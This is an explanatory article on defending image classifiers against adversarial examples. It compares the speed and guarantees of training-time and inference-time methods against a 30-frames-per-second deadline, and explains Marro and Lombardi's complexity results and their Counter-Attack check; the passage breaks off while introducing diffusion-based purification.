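# Real-time defence against adversarial examples: the speed and guarantees of training-time and inference-time methods

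## What is an inference-time defence, and how is its cost measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network changes its answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Many of the defences researchers have proposed do their main work once, while engineers train the network. Inference-time defences do extra work on every input while the network is in use, which delays each answer. A photo-sorting service can tolerate a delay of half a second per picture, but a car that recognises a pedestrian half a second late may not have time to brake.

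In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the field to security work by Battista Biggio and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by altering their inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so testing a network on ordinary noisy images reveals little about them.

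### Measuring the size of a change

An image can be treated as a list of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness. Researchers commonly use two norms to measure a change to that list. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The radius, ε, is the largest change under consideration, measured in the chosen norm.

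A toy classifier for four-pixel images adds the brightness of the first and third pixels, subtracts that of the second and fourth, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. For an image with brightness values 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 0.2. If an attacker darkens the first and third pixels by 0.06 and brightens the other two by 0.06, the total falls to −0.04 and the answer changes. This perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.06 and an L2 norm of 0.12. Changing a single pixel by 0.12 gives the same L2 norm but can lower the total only to 0.08, so the answer is still "stop sign".

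The two norms can differ more when an image has more pixels. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of one defence on CIFAR-10 at two customary limits, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Changing every number in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm and limit are also given.

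### Robustness, certificates and accuracy

A classifier is locally robust at an input, for a given ε, if every input within distance ε gets the same answer. In the four-pixel example, moving each pixel by at most t lowers the total by at most 4t, so no L-infinity change smaller than 0.05 can flip the answer, and this limit is exact. This argument is a certificate, meaning a proof, computed for one input, that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction. The proof is trivial because the toy classifier is linear. Proofs about deep networks, which are nonlinear, can take far longer to compute than the prediction itself.

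A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the four pixels show a tree, the proof still holds, but the classifier is wrong at every point of the neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer while the network runs. The usual score is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen radius.

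Empirical robustness is a network's accuracy under the attacks that have been tried. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a weak attack misses perturbations that a better one would find. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound, since a proof method may fail on inputs that are in fact robust. Suppose that, at a given perturbation radius, 60 of 100 test images are correctly classified and certified, and 75 are still correctly classified under the best known attack. The true robust accuracy on those images at that radius is then between 60% and 75%.

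A defence's published robust accuracy can fall sharply under an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. In the study by Croce and colleagues, one defence's robust accuracy fell from a published 51.02% to 3.7% under such an attack.

### Paying in training or at every input

Adversarial training is the standard training-time defence, and it is a min-max problem. The aim is to choose the network's parameters θ so as to

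minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The training program attacks each image as it goes. It takes several small steps that raise the loss, pulls the image back inside the radius whenever it strays out, and then adjusts the parameters to do better on the altered image. All this makes training dearer, but the finished network needs only one forward pass per input (one evaluation of the network), like any other. It comes with no guarantee. The inner search finds only an approximate maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

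Brau and colleagues sort four families of methods by when they do their work:

| Family | How it works | When | More robust network? | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | Training | Yes | No |
| Formal verification | Software tries to prove that a finished network is robust at an input | Use | No | Yes |
| Randomized smoothing | Takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input | Both | Yes | Yes, with a stated probability |
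| Lipschitz-bounded networks | Limits how strongly the network can magnify a change | Both | Yes | Yes |

Randomized smoothing needs work during both training and inference, because the vote is only useful if the network has been trained to cope with noise. A Lipschitz-bounded network has its limit built in during training and then needs only one forward pass to produce both the answer and the certificate, whereas smoothing needs many. The label "inference-time" therefore describes when a method does its work but not how much computation it takes.

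*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) compares the two approaches directly, timing the most computationally demanding defence of each kind on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the training-time defence raised the time for one training step from 2.48 to 4.69 ms and added no time in use. The inference-time defence left training unchanged but raised the time per image from 1.60 to 2,470 ms. For each incoming image, it weighed 100 stored training images as candidates for the clean original, under five sampled settings of the network's parameters. On three small numerical datasets, the same method took about five times as long as the undefended model, for example 3.39 ms against 0.63 ms for predicting wine quality. The overhead here came mostly from the size of the input.

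### A camera at 30 frames a second

Whether 3 ms or 2,470 ms is acceptable depends on the deadline. From here on, the example is a camera that takes 30 frames a second, so the deadline is the 33 ms between frames. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) also sets the deadline of an automatic braking system as one divided by the frame rate.

The network can rarely use the whole interval. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) lists controllers at the DIII-D fusion facility in the United States. One, which damps fast oscillations in the plasma, runs on a cycle of about 5 ms, with 0.65 ms available for the network. Reading sensors, computing physical quantities and commanding the hardware take up the rest. For the camera, if the undefended detector takes 10 ms and everything else takes 3 ms, a defence has 20 ms, enough for two more forward passes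 one after the other.

A few milliseconds can determine whether a system keeps up with its camera. The image-recognition circuit in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) takes 34.04 ms per image, and its camera delivers a frame every 37.49 ms, which leaves about 3.4 ms to spare. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, or one frame every 33.3 ms, the circuit would be late on every frame.

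### How authors report run time

The most portable unit is the forward pass. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), a defence for models that match images to text, runs the image encoder 14 times per picture: once on the original, twice on probes, ten times on further views of the picture and once on a weakly altered copy. It needs no backward passes, which compute gradients and which some rival defences repeat several times per image. At 2 ms a pass, 14 passes in sequence take 28 ms and fit between two frames. At 10 ms a pass, they take 140 ms. A chip with spare capacity may also process several copies at once, so that 14 passes take less than 14 times as long as one. Counts of arithmetic operations don't determine running time either, because they leave out how much of the work can run in parallel and how long the chip waits for memory, as *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021)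 explains.

Many papers instead give running time as a multiple of the undefended model's. Croce and colleagues measured nine defences at between 2 and 518 times the running time of the underlying network, and cautioned that the ratio depends on the classifier, the hardware and the quality of the code. At the low end, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that a simple version of its image filter slowed an object detector by 3.6% and the full version by a factor of 2.5. A detector that takes 20 ms would take about 21 ms with the simple version and 50 ms with the full one.

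The reported increase also depends on the baseline. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) gives a fivefold increase over the earlier cleaning method it builds on, so the increase over an undefended network is not fivefold.

Deadlines are set in milliseconds, but a time reported in milliseconds can refer to either latency or throughput. Latency is the time from an input's arrival to its answer, and throughput is the number of inputs processed per second. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of a machine that processes a batch of 100 inputs in one second. Its throughput is 100 per second, yet each answer takes a full second. Dividing the second by 100 gives "10 ms per image", which is misleading for a camera system because it receives one frame at a time and cannot wait to fill a batch. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) measures latency and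 throughput separately. Its single-stream test sends one input at a time and scores latency, while its offline test supplies all the data at once and scores throughput with no limit on latency. For a system with deadlines, the relevant figure is latency at batch size one.

A system with high throughput may still fall behind live video. A fruit-counting system in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reached 45 to 54 frames a second at full speed, but its designers also tested it on video at 30 frames a second. It processed every frame in that test, with 99% of the gaps between outputs under 40 ms. Detection took 16 to 19 ms per frame and tracking took 15 to 19 ms, so some frames needed more in total than the 33 ms between frames. The system could keep pace because it detects objects in one frame while tracking those in the previous one. The camera example here uses the stricter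 requirement that the system answer each frame within 33 ms.

### Why timings from different machines do not compare

A time in milliseconds applies only to the machine it was measured on. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) reports that an object detector running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, took 65 ms per frame with an added accelerator chip and about 2,000 ms without it.

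Running times can't be converted from one machine to another by a fixed factor, because the ratio depends on the network. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, ran the same vision networks on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. Their object detector took 592 ms on the older V100 and 103 to 107 ms on the H100, a ratio of between five and six. Their segmentation network, which labels every pixel, took 1,728 ms on the V100 and 149 to 155 ms on the H100, a ratio above eleven. Using the detector's ratio to convert the segmentation network's time would give a result wrong by a factor of about two.

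Which hardware is faster can depend on the size of the network. Chen and colleagues found that their smallest network answered within 3.6 microseconds on a single processor core and 28 microseconds on an A100 GPU, while a network of 1.4 million parameters took up to 203 microseconds on the core and 82 on the A100 (99% of cycles finished within these times). Handing work to a GPU takes a fixed amount of time, and a small network does too little arithmetic for the GPU's speed to make up for it. When two papers report 20 ms and 40 ms for different defences on different hardware, the figures do not show which defence is faster. A fair comparison requires running both on the same machine, with the same network and batch size.

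Other programs running on the machine also affect the measured time. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a classifier on the main processor slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 ms when that processor was 75% loaded, while a version on the GPU stayed near 10.6 ms. When Chen and colleagues ran four busy programs on the same core as one of their controllers, the controller missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. It missed none once they gave it priority over the other programs.

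### Averages, worst cases and kinds of deadline

Shojaei and colleagues timed an object detector on the H100. It took 76 to 78 ms on average, but the slowest one in a thousand inputs took at least 103 to 107 ms. At 30 frames a second, a delay that long occurs about every 33 seconds, so their benchmark scores driving tasks on the 99.9th percentile, the time within which 99.9% of answers arrive.

A latency percentile still describes only the inputs that were tested. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves "worst case" for a proven maximum and surveys attacks that aim to slow a network down. One such attack fills an image with phantom objects. It raised the number of candidate objects a detector had to sort from 101 to about 19,000, and the time per image from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, which would exceed the camera's 33 ms limit. It is unclear how practical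 this attack is, because a separate evaluation found that four related attacks do not transfer from one detector version to another. But if an inference-time defence's running time depends on the input, an attacker could try to slow it down, and its average time on ordinary images does not limit how long it could take under attack.

How much a delay matters depends on whether the deadline is soft or hard. Under a soft deadline, a late answer loses value but the system carries on. For example, a fruit counter that drops a frame miscounts slightly. Under a hard deadline, as in an aircraft's electronic flight controls, a late answer is a failure of the whole system. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting slack, which is the deadline minus the finishing time, and tardiness, which is how late the answer is. A frame due at 33 ms that finishes at 41 ms has a slack of −8 ms and a tardiness of 8 ms.

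For a soft deadline, the share of late frames and how much their lateness varies are probably enough to judge a defence. A hard deadline requires a proven upper limit on the combined running time of the network and the defence, on the hardware that will run them. The circuit in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* comes close to this because every decision takes 2,269,477 clock cycles, regardless of the image. The braking system in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* does not come close, because its detector is chosen to meet the deadline under average conditions, and once a frame has been sent, the system finishes processing it even if the answer will be late. Many engineers would call braking a hard-deadline task, but this design treats the deadline as soft, so the car's fallback when no answer arrives in time becomes part of the defence.

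## Is checking one input easier than training for robustness?

An inference-time defence delays every answer, so it needs an advantage over training a robust network once. One advantage comes from complexity theory, which ranks problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that, in the worst case, deciding whether a trained network is robust at one input is an easier problem than finding parameters that make it robust there. They also designed a run-time check, Counter-Attack, that uses this difference. The easier problem is still hard, though, and even an approximate version of the check is too slow for a camera at 30 frames a second.

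### Attacking a network is NP-complete

The theorems concern ReLU networks, which add numbers, multiply them by constants and apply the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The inputs have finite precision, as 8-bit images do. Every input takes up the same number of bits, and any two different inputs differ by at least μ.

Attacking such a network f at an input x means answering a yes-or-no question:

does an x′ exist with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

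Finding x′ may take a long search, but checking it is quick. A forward pass shows that the network's answer has changed, and subtracting the original input from x′ shows that the input has changed by no more than ε. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this kind, which a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

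A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program can rewrite every problem in NP as a case of it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. To show that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to rewrite one known NP-complete problem in this way, which is called a reduction. Marro and Lombardi start from 3SAT, an NP-complete problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions, each offering up to three alternatives joined by "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables meets every condition.

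Their reduction turns a formula with n variables into a network with n input pixels. The starting image is grey, with every pixel at 0.5, and ε is 0.5 in the L-infinity norm, so the attacker may set each pixel to any value between 0 and 1. A pixel brighter than 0.5 stands for "true" and any other pixel for "false". The network outputs 0 on the grey image, whatever the formula. On every other image, it outputs 1 if the pixels' truth values satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. A successful attack therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

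The formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" needs two pixels. The image (0.9, 0.2) makes a true and b false, which meets both conditions, so the output changes from 0 to 1. For the formula "a and not a", no image changes the output, so the network is robust at the grey image.

A ReLU network can evaluate formulas because ReLUs can act as logic gates. The expression (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ))/μ equals 0 when x is zero or negative and 1 when x is at least μ, and finite precision rules out the values in between. Applying this expression to a + b gives "or", applying it to a + b − 1 gives "and", and 1 − a gives "not". A program can write out the whole network in polynomial time, so a fast method for attacking every ReLU network would solve 3SAT fast.

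The theorem holds for the L2 norm as well as L-infinity, and for attacks that aim at one particular wrong answer. It also implies that certifying an input, which means showing that no adversarial example x′ exists, is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP have short proofs for their "no" answers, and here a single adversarial example proves that an input is not robust. Unless NP = coNP, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness.

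### Finding robust parameters is a level harder

Training wraps a second search, for parameters θ, around the attacker's. For a single input x, the yes-or-no version of adversarial training's min-max problem is:

do valid parameters θ exist such that f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) for every x′ within ε of x?

Even if someone supplies such parameters, checking them is no longer quick, because it means certifying the network at x. Questions of the form "does a y exist such that a quick check succeeds for all z?" make up the class Σ2P (pronounced "sigma-two-P"). They are like asking whether the first player in a two-move game can pick a y that the opponent cannot defeat with any z. Equivalently, Σ2P contains the problems that would be in NP if an oracle could answer NP questions in a single step.

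Marro and Lombardi proved that finding robust parameters is Σ2P-complete. They start from the problem of deciding, for a formula with two groups of variables, whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. They store the first group in the network's parameters, each of which must be 0 or 1, and the second group in the pixels. As before, the network outputs 0 on the grey image and the formula's value on every other image. The parameters are robust exactly when no image makes the formula true.

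With one parameter s and one pixel t, the formula "s and t" has a robust setting, because s = 0 keeps the output at 0 for any value of t. The formula "s or t" has no robust setting, because a bright pixel (t = 1) makes the output 1 for either value of s.

P, NP and Σ2P are the lowest levels of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further level adds an alternation between "exists" and "for all". Most complexity theorists believe the levels are all different. If two neighbouring levels were equal, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning every higher level would equal them too. If the hierarchy does not collapse, finding robust parameters is strictly harder than attacking, and even a program that got instant answers to NP questions could not solve every case of the training problem in polynomial time.

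### The condition on valid parameters

A network whose weights are all zero gives the same answer to every image, so it is perfectly robust but useless. If training could set every weight freely, with no other requirement, the answer to the question above would always be "yes" and the problem would be trivial. The theorem's relevance to real training therefore depends on what "valid" means.

Marro and Lombardi define valid parameters with a polynomial-time function v_f, which returns 1 for the settings that the search may use. Their published definition requires the network to be robust *if* its parameters are valid, so any invalid setting would satisfy it automatically. Their proof requires parameters that are valid *and* robust, which is the sensible reading.

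The function can be any polynomial-time test. It could require 90% accuracy on a fixed list of labelled images, which takes one forward pass per image to check and rules out the constant network if the list contains enough classes. The hardness proof uses a different test, which fixes every weight at a value that encodes the formula, except for the zeros and ones that represent logical variables. This test doesn't require the network to be accurate.

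In this construction, the goal is a constant network. The attacker may choose any image with brightness values from 0 to 1, so parameters are robust only if the network outputs 0 on every such image. Making the network constant is hard because only a set of restricted switches can be changed, whereas it would be easy if the other weights could be changed too.

The theorem shows that robust training is Σ2P-hard when the constraints on the parameters can be arbitrary. In ordinary training, the optimiser may change every weight, and the constraint is that the resulting model must be accurate. This problem may well be just as hard, since an accuracy requirement also makes the acceptable values of each weight depend on the others in complicated ways, but that needs a separate proof.

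### How Counter-Attack works

Counter-Attack uses an attack as a defence. The operator fixes a norm and a radius ε, and for each incoming input the system then takes four steps:

1. The network computes its answer.
2. An attack program searches for the nearest input that gets a different answer.
3. If the nearest such input is farther away than ε, the system returns the network's answer.
4. Otherwise, the system flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower and more robust fallback, such as a person.

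Counter-Attack can protect against an attacker who altered an input, even without receiving the original. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Counter-Attack receives x′ and searches the region within ε of it. Distance is symmetric, so that region contains x, which gets a different answer from x′. An exact attack, meaning one that always finds the nearest input with a different answer, must then find something within ε, and the system flags x′. No perturbation of size up to ε can therefore both change the answer and avoid a flag, regardless of how the network works or was trained.

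Because of the same symmetry, the system also flags some unaltered images. If x′ is an adversarial example within ε of an unaltered image x, then the search starting from x finds x′, and the system flags x. In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the attacked image had a sum of −0.04, so changing each pixel by 0.01 takes it to the point where the classifier's answer changes, and a check with ε = 0.06 flags it. The original image had a sum of 0.2, so changing each pixel by 0.05 takes it to the same point, and the check flags it as well.

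The more robust the network already is, the fewer inputs Counter-Attack flags and the more it answers. It flags nothing if the network is robust at every input, and everything if the network is robust at none. Marro and Lombardi therefore present Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training.

A check in one norm also gives some protection in others, though often not much. An L-infinity check at 8/255 covers L2 changes of length up to 8/255, or 0.031, far below the customary L2 limit of 0.5. When an L2 check is used to cover L-infinity changes, the protected radius is divided by the square root of the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 check at 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255.

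### Attacks beyond the radius, and forced flags

An attacker who may use a larger radius ε′ can get past the check only by finding an x′ within ε′ of the original that gets a wrong answer and is itself robust at radius ε. Whether such an x′ exists is again a question with "exists" followed by "for all", and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ2P-complete. Their reduction encodes two logical variables in each pixel. The half of the brightness range that the pixel falls in encodes the variable that the attacker chooses, and the quarter within that half encodes the other variable. The check's radius reaches both quarters of the half the attacker chose, but not the other half.

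In training-time defence, the defender's problem is at the Σ2P level of the polynomial hierarchy and the attacker's is at the NP level. Counter-Attack swaps the two. Another theorem in the same paper shows that attacking a classifier is at most one level of the hierarchy above running it, so no defence can do better by this measure.

This hardness is a worst-case property, and it gives no protection on a simple network. With ε = 0.04, Counter-Attack accepts the four-pixel image because the answer changes only at a distance of 0.05. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must lower the sum from 0.2 to −0.16, which takes a change of 0.09 to each pixel. The attacker can find that change without a search, by pushing the same pixels further in the same direction. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when ε′ is much larger than ε. If ε′ is large enough, the attacker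 can replace the stop sign with a clear picture of something else.

The figure of 0.09 is the sum of 0.05 and 0.04, and the same addition gives a limit that holds for any network, including the easy ones that the hardness result doesn't cover. If d is the distance from the original image to the nearest input with a different answer, any misclassified image that the check accepts is at least d + ε from the original in L2 or L-infinity, leaving aside the rounding of pixel values. On a straight line from the original to that image, the last stretch of length ε must all get the wrong answer, or the check would have flagged the image. That stretch therefore starts at least d from the original.

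Attackers can also try to cause flags rather than wrong answers. The guarantee does not cover this, because a flag counts as a failed attack in the theorem. In the four-pixel example with ε = 0.04, changing each pixel by 0.01 lowers the sum to 0.16. The answer is still "stop sign", but the image is now exactly 0.04 from the point where the answer changes, so the check flags it.

An alteration of size ε can bring an input closer to a different answer by at most ε. An attacker limited to ε therefore cannot force a flag on an input whose distance d from a different answer is more than 2ε, but can on any input with a smaller d. Preventing both wrong answers and forced flags at ε requires a network that is robust at 2ε, and that robustness has to come from training. No person can review a flagged frame from a car's camera within 33 ms, and an attacker who gets every frame flagged has in effect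 switched the car to its fallback.

### What cheaper checks still guarantee

Exact attacks use mathematical solvers that are slow even on small networks. A practical version of Counter-Attack would use a faster method instead, and what it could still guarantee would depend on that method.

A heuristic attack searches for an adversarial example, usually by following gradients, but is not guaranteed to find the nearest one. Any example it finds within ε proves that the input is not robust, so every flag is justified. However, the search can miss adversarial examples that do exist. It may miss the original image from which an attacker built x′, and the system then returns a wrong answer without a flag.

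A lower-bounding method instead proves that no input with a different answer lies closer than some distance. If that distance is larger than ε, the input is certified. If it is smaller, the system may flag an input that is actually robust, because the bound may be loose. Only lower bounds preserve the guarantee that no accepted answer has changed because of a perturbation of up to ε.

A quick attack can reject many fragile inputs early, and a lower bound can then certify many of the rest. Some inputs will remain undecided, and a system with a deadline would have to flag them.

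### How close heuristic attacks come to the true distance

Heuristic attacks might be good enough without a guarantee if their estimates were always close to the true distance, or wrong by a consistent proportion. An attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as useful as an exact one, because the operator could correct for the error.

Marro and Lombardi tested this on 2,241 MNIST digits and 2,269 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset they built three small networks and trained each in three ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus changes that make exact solving easier. The networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. On each image they ran six published attacks and a random-noise search, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then compared its L-infinity distance with the exact minimum distance computed by the solver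 MIPVerify. They published the resulting adversarial examples as a dataset, UG100.

The attacks were run with two groups of settings. The slower, "strong" settings overestimated the distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the networks. The faster, "balanced" settings did about as well, overestimating it by 4.65% and 2.04%. The errors were also regular, as a straight-line fit between the attacks' distances and the true ones explained at least 99% of the variation on average.

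The averages hide a pattern that matters for defence. Under the balanced settings, the overestimate was larger for the adversarially trained version of every network than for the normally trained one:

| Network | Parameters | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.68% | 2.87% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 4.09% | 4.90% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 5.43% | 9.50% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.71% | 4.18% |
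| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.53% | 2.92% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.06% | 3.12% |

Counter-Attack needs a robust network to keep its flags rare, and those are the networks on which the attacks were less accurate.

Overestimating the distance can make the system accept inputs it should reject. With ε at 8/255 and an overestimate of 2%, it would wrongly accept inputs whose true distance is between about 7.84/255 and 8/255. Marro and Lombardi correct for this by fitting a line that deliberately errs on the low side. They aimed for a corrected distance that would be too large for only 1% of images. On images not used in the fit, the share was close to 1% for nearly every network and about 4% for the worst, a CIFAR-10 network.

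These figures come from ordinary test images, but in use an attacker would choose the input. An attacker who knows which heuristic the system runs can mount an adaptive attack by searching for an x′ that the model misclassifies and on which the heuristic also fails. UG100 contains no inputs chosen this way, so a 1% error rate on its images does not apply to images under attack.

The comparison has smaller limitations too. The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of images correctly, far below what larger networks achieve. The comparison also excludes cases where the solver did not find the exact distance. These made up 12% of cases on average for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, but 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If these cases are also harder for heuristic attacks, the true errors are larger than the reported ones.

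### How long the check takes

The whole experiment, including the solver, the strong attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. The balanced attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer with a consumer NVIDIA GTX 1060 graphics card. Because the hardware differs, these times are only roughly comparable.

If the desktop run covered every image on all nine networks for its dataset, it made about 40,600 checks, or one every 0.7 seconds. That is more than 20 times the camera's 33 ms, and the networks are tiny by current standards. The 0.7 seconds is a throughput figure, so a single image may take longer. The same calculation for the full process gives a little over an hour of single-core time per check.

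A larger network would take far longer, because attacks run the model many times. Two of the attacks in the balanced group, the Basic Iterative Method and projected gradient descent (PGD), each try up to 50 search radii with 200 gradient steps at each, or up to 10,000 steps per image. At 10 ms per forward pass, the forward passes alone would take up to 100 seconds per attack.

Marro and Lombardi also tried budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the model. They left out two of the stronger attacks, whose number of calls depends on how many images they process together. With the smallest budget, PGD ran ten searches of ten steps each. They report the accuracy at each budget only in graphs, and conclude that an attack called DeepFool gives adequate distances in very few calls. At its full settings, DeepFool used alone overestimated the distance by 6% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on MNIST. At 2 ms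 per call, even 100 calls in sequence take 200 ms. To fit into the camera's spare 20 ms, each call would have to take 0.2 ms or less.

Counter-Attack needs less computation if it doesn't measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A single search for an input within ε that changes the answer is then enough, perhaps with ten gradient steps. But each step needs a forward and a backward pass. If each pass takes 2 ms, ten steps take 40 ms, which still misses the deadline. Skipping the measurement also leaves the operator with no distance to correct.

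If the detector takes 10 ms per pass, the camera has time for about one gradient step. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, a one-step attack, overestimated the distance by 32% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on MNIST when used on its own, even with a search over many step sizes. A one-step check that meets the camera's deadline would therefore miss many fragile inputs.

### Do the theorems explain why defences fail?

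Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ2P helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only the worst case, and that the networks in their proofs may never arise in practice. But they point out that in logic, problems with "exists" followed by "for all" are much harder to solve in practice than satisfiability problems, which have only "exists". They expect a similar gap between robust training, which has the first form, and attacking, which has the second.

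The record of broken defences is weak evidence for this, because it includes many defences that work at run time. Marro and Lombardi's examples include detectors of adversarial examples, a method that cleans inputs before classification, and the adaptive defences that Croce and colleagues tested. If defences failed mainly because the training problem is harder, run-time defences should have done noticeably better. Marro and Lombardi also note that an attacker can study the finished model, needs only one input to succeed, and doesn't have to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary images. These advantages would explain the failures of both kinds of defence.

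A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. Attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete, yet simple gradient methods do it routinely, and in the UG100 experiment they came within a few per cent of the best possible attack. Adversarial training may likewise find fairly robust parameters for realistic networks, even though robust training is Σ2P-complete. Settling the question would require proofs about typical networks and data, which Marro and Lombardi note are very difficult except in special cases.

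Some restricted classifiers can be checked in polynomial time. For those that compare a quadratic function of the input with a threshold, an algorithm either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. Engineers can also design networks whose certificates are easy to compute.

Defences other than Counter-Attack can also swap the roles of attacker and defender. Some adjust the model's parameters to each group of inputs that arrives, so an attacker has to anticipate the adjustment when choosing inputs, which is again one search inside another. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that their result for larger radii extends to these defences but leave the proof to others.

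### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness implies only that no polynomial-time method solves every case, unless P = NP. To get a lower bound on running time, researchers used to also assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999. Under this hypothesis, solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The attack reduction turns n variables into n pixels, so the hypothesis implies that an exact attack, and therefore an exact check, could take time exponential in the number of pixels.

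In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, "The Exponential Time Refutation", *Computational Complexity*). The new algorithm solves 3SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, according to Aaronson (2026, *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*). The computer-checked version of the proof has a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis (Root.cz, *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*). The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

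Marro and Lombardi's results don't rely on the hypothesis, so attacking is still NP-complete and finding robust parameters is still Σ2P-complete. The second problem is strictly harder than the first unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. But NP-hardness and the hypothesis together no longer support the claim that exact checks must take exponential time in the worst case.

The refutation does not make exact checks practical either. For a million variables, √log n is only about 3.7, so the algorithm would still need about e^269,000 steps. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which published a separate refutation, states in its paper that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Impagliazzo, interviewed for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), expected almost no one outside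 the field to see immediate consequences.

By a rough calculation, using the new algorithm on the largest network in UG100 would take longer than trying every possible input image. A program would first have to rewrite the network's arithmetic as a 3SAT formula, with extra variables for the intermediate results. Even with one variable for each of the 79,510 parameters, the algorithm would need about e^23,700 steps, ignoring constant factors. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which makes about e^4,350 possible images.

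## Do defences that clean inputs at run time work, and how slow are they?

Counter-Attack flags a fragile input and passes it to a fallback. Most other inference-time defences try to classify every input, by cleaning the image first or by adjusting the network to each input. The versions covered here offer no certificate, so the evidence for them comes from tests. Many of those tests assumed an attacker who did not know about the defence. When researchers have repeated them with an attacker who did, scores have usually fallen sharply.

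### Purifying the input

Purification alters the input before the classifier runs. One kind works by optimisation. It needs a score A that a program can compute without knowing the correct label, and that tends to be higher for attacked images than for clean ones. The defence then looks for a small correction δ to the incoming image x:

minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_d of A(x + δ),

where ε_d limits the size of the correction. The search is usually PGD, the same gradient method that attackers use, and each step costs one forward and one backward pass.

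SOAP, which Changhao Shi and colleagues published in 2021, makes two altered copies of the image and measures how much the classifier's outputs on them differ, since a network should give similar outputs for two versions of a clean image. It takes five steps, with two copies at each, and repeats them for eleven values of ε_d. Croce and colleagues count 110 forward and 110 backward passes for this, plus one forward pass for the final answer. HD, a purifier that lowers the network's confidence in its first answer, needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes.

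The other main kind of purification uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Image generators start from pure noise and remove it over many steps. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the incoming image instead:

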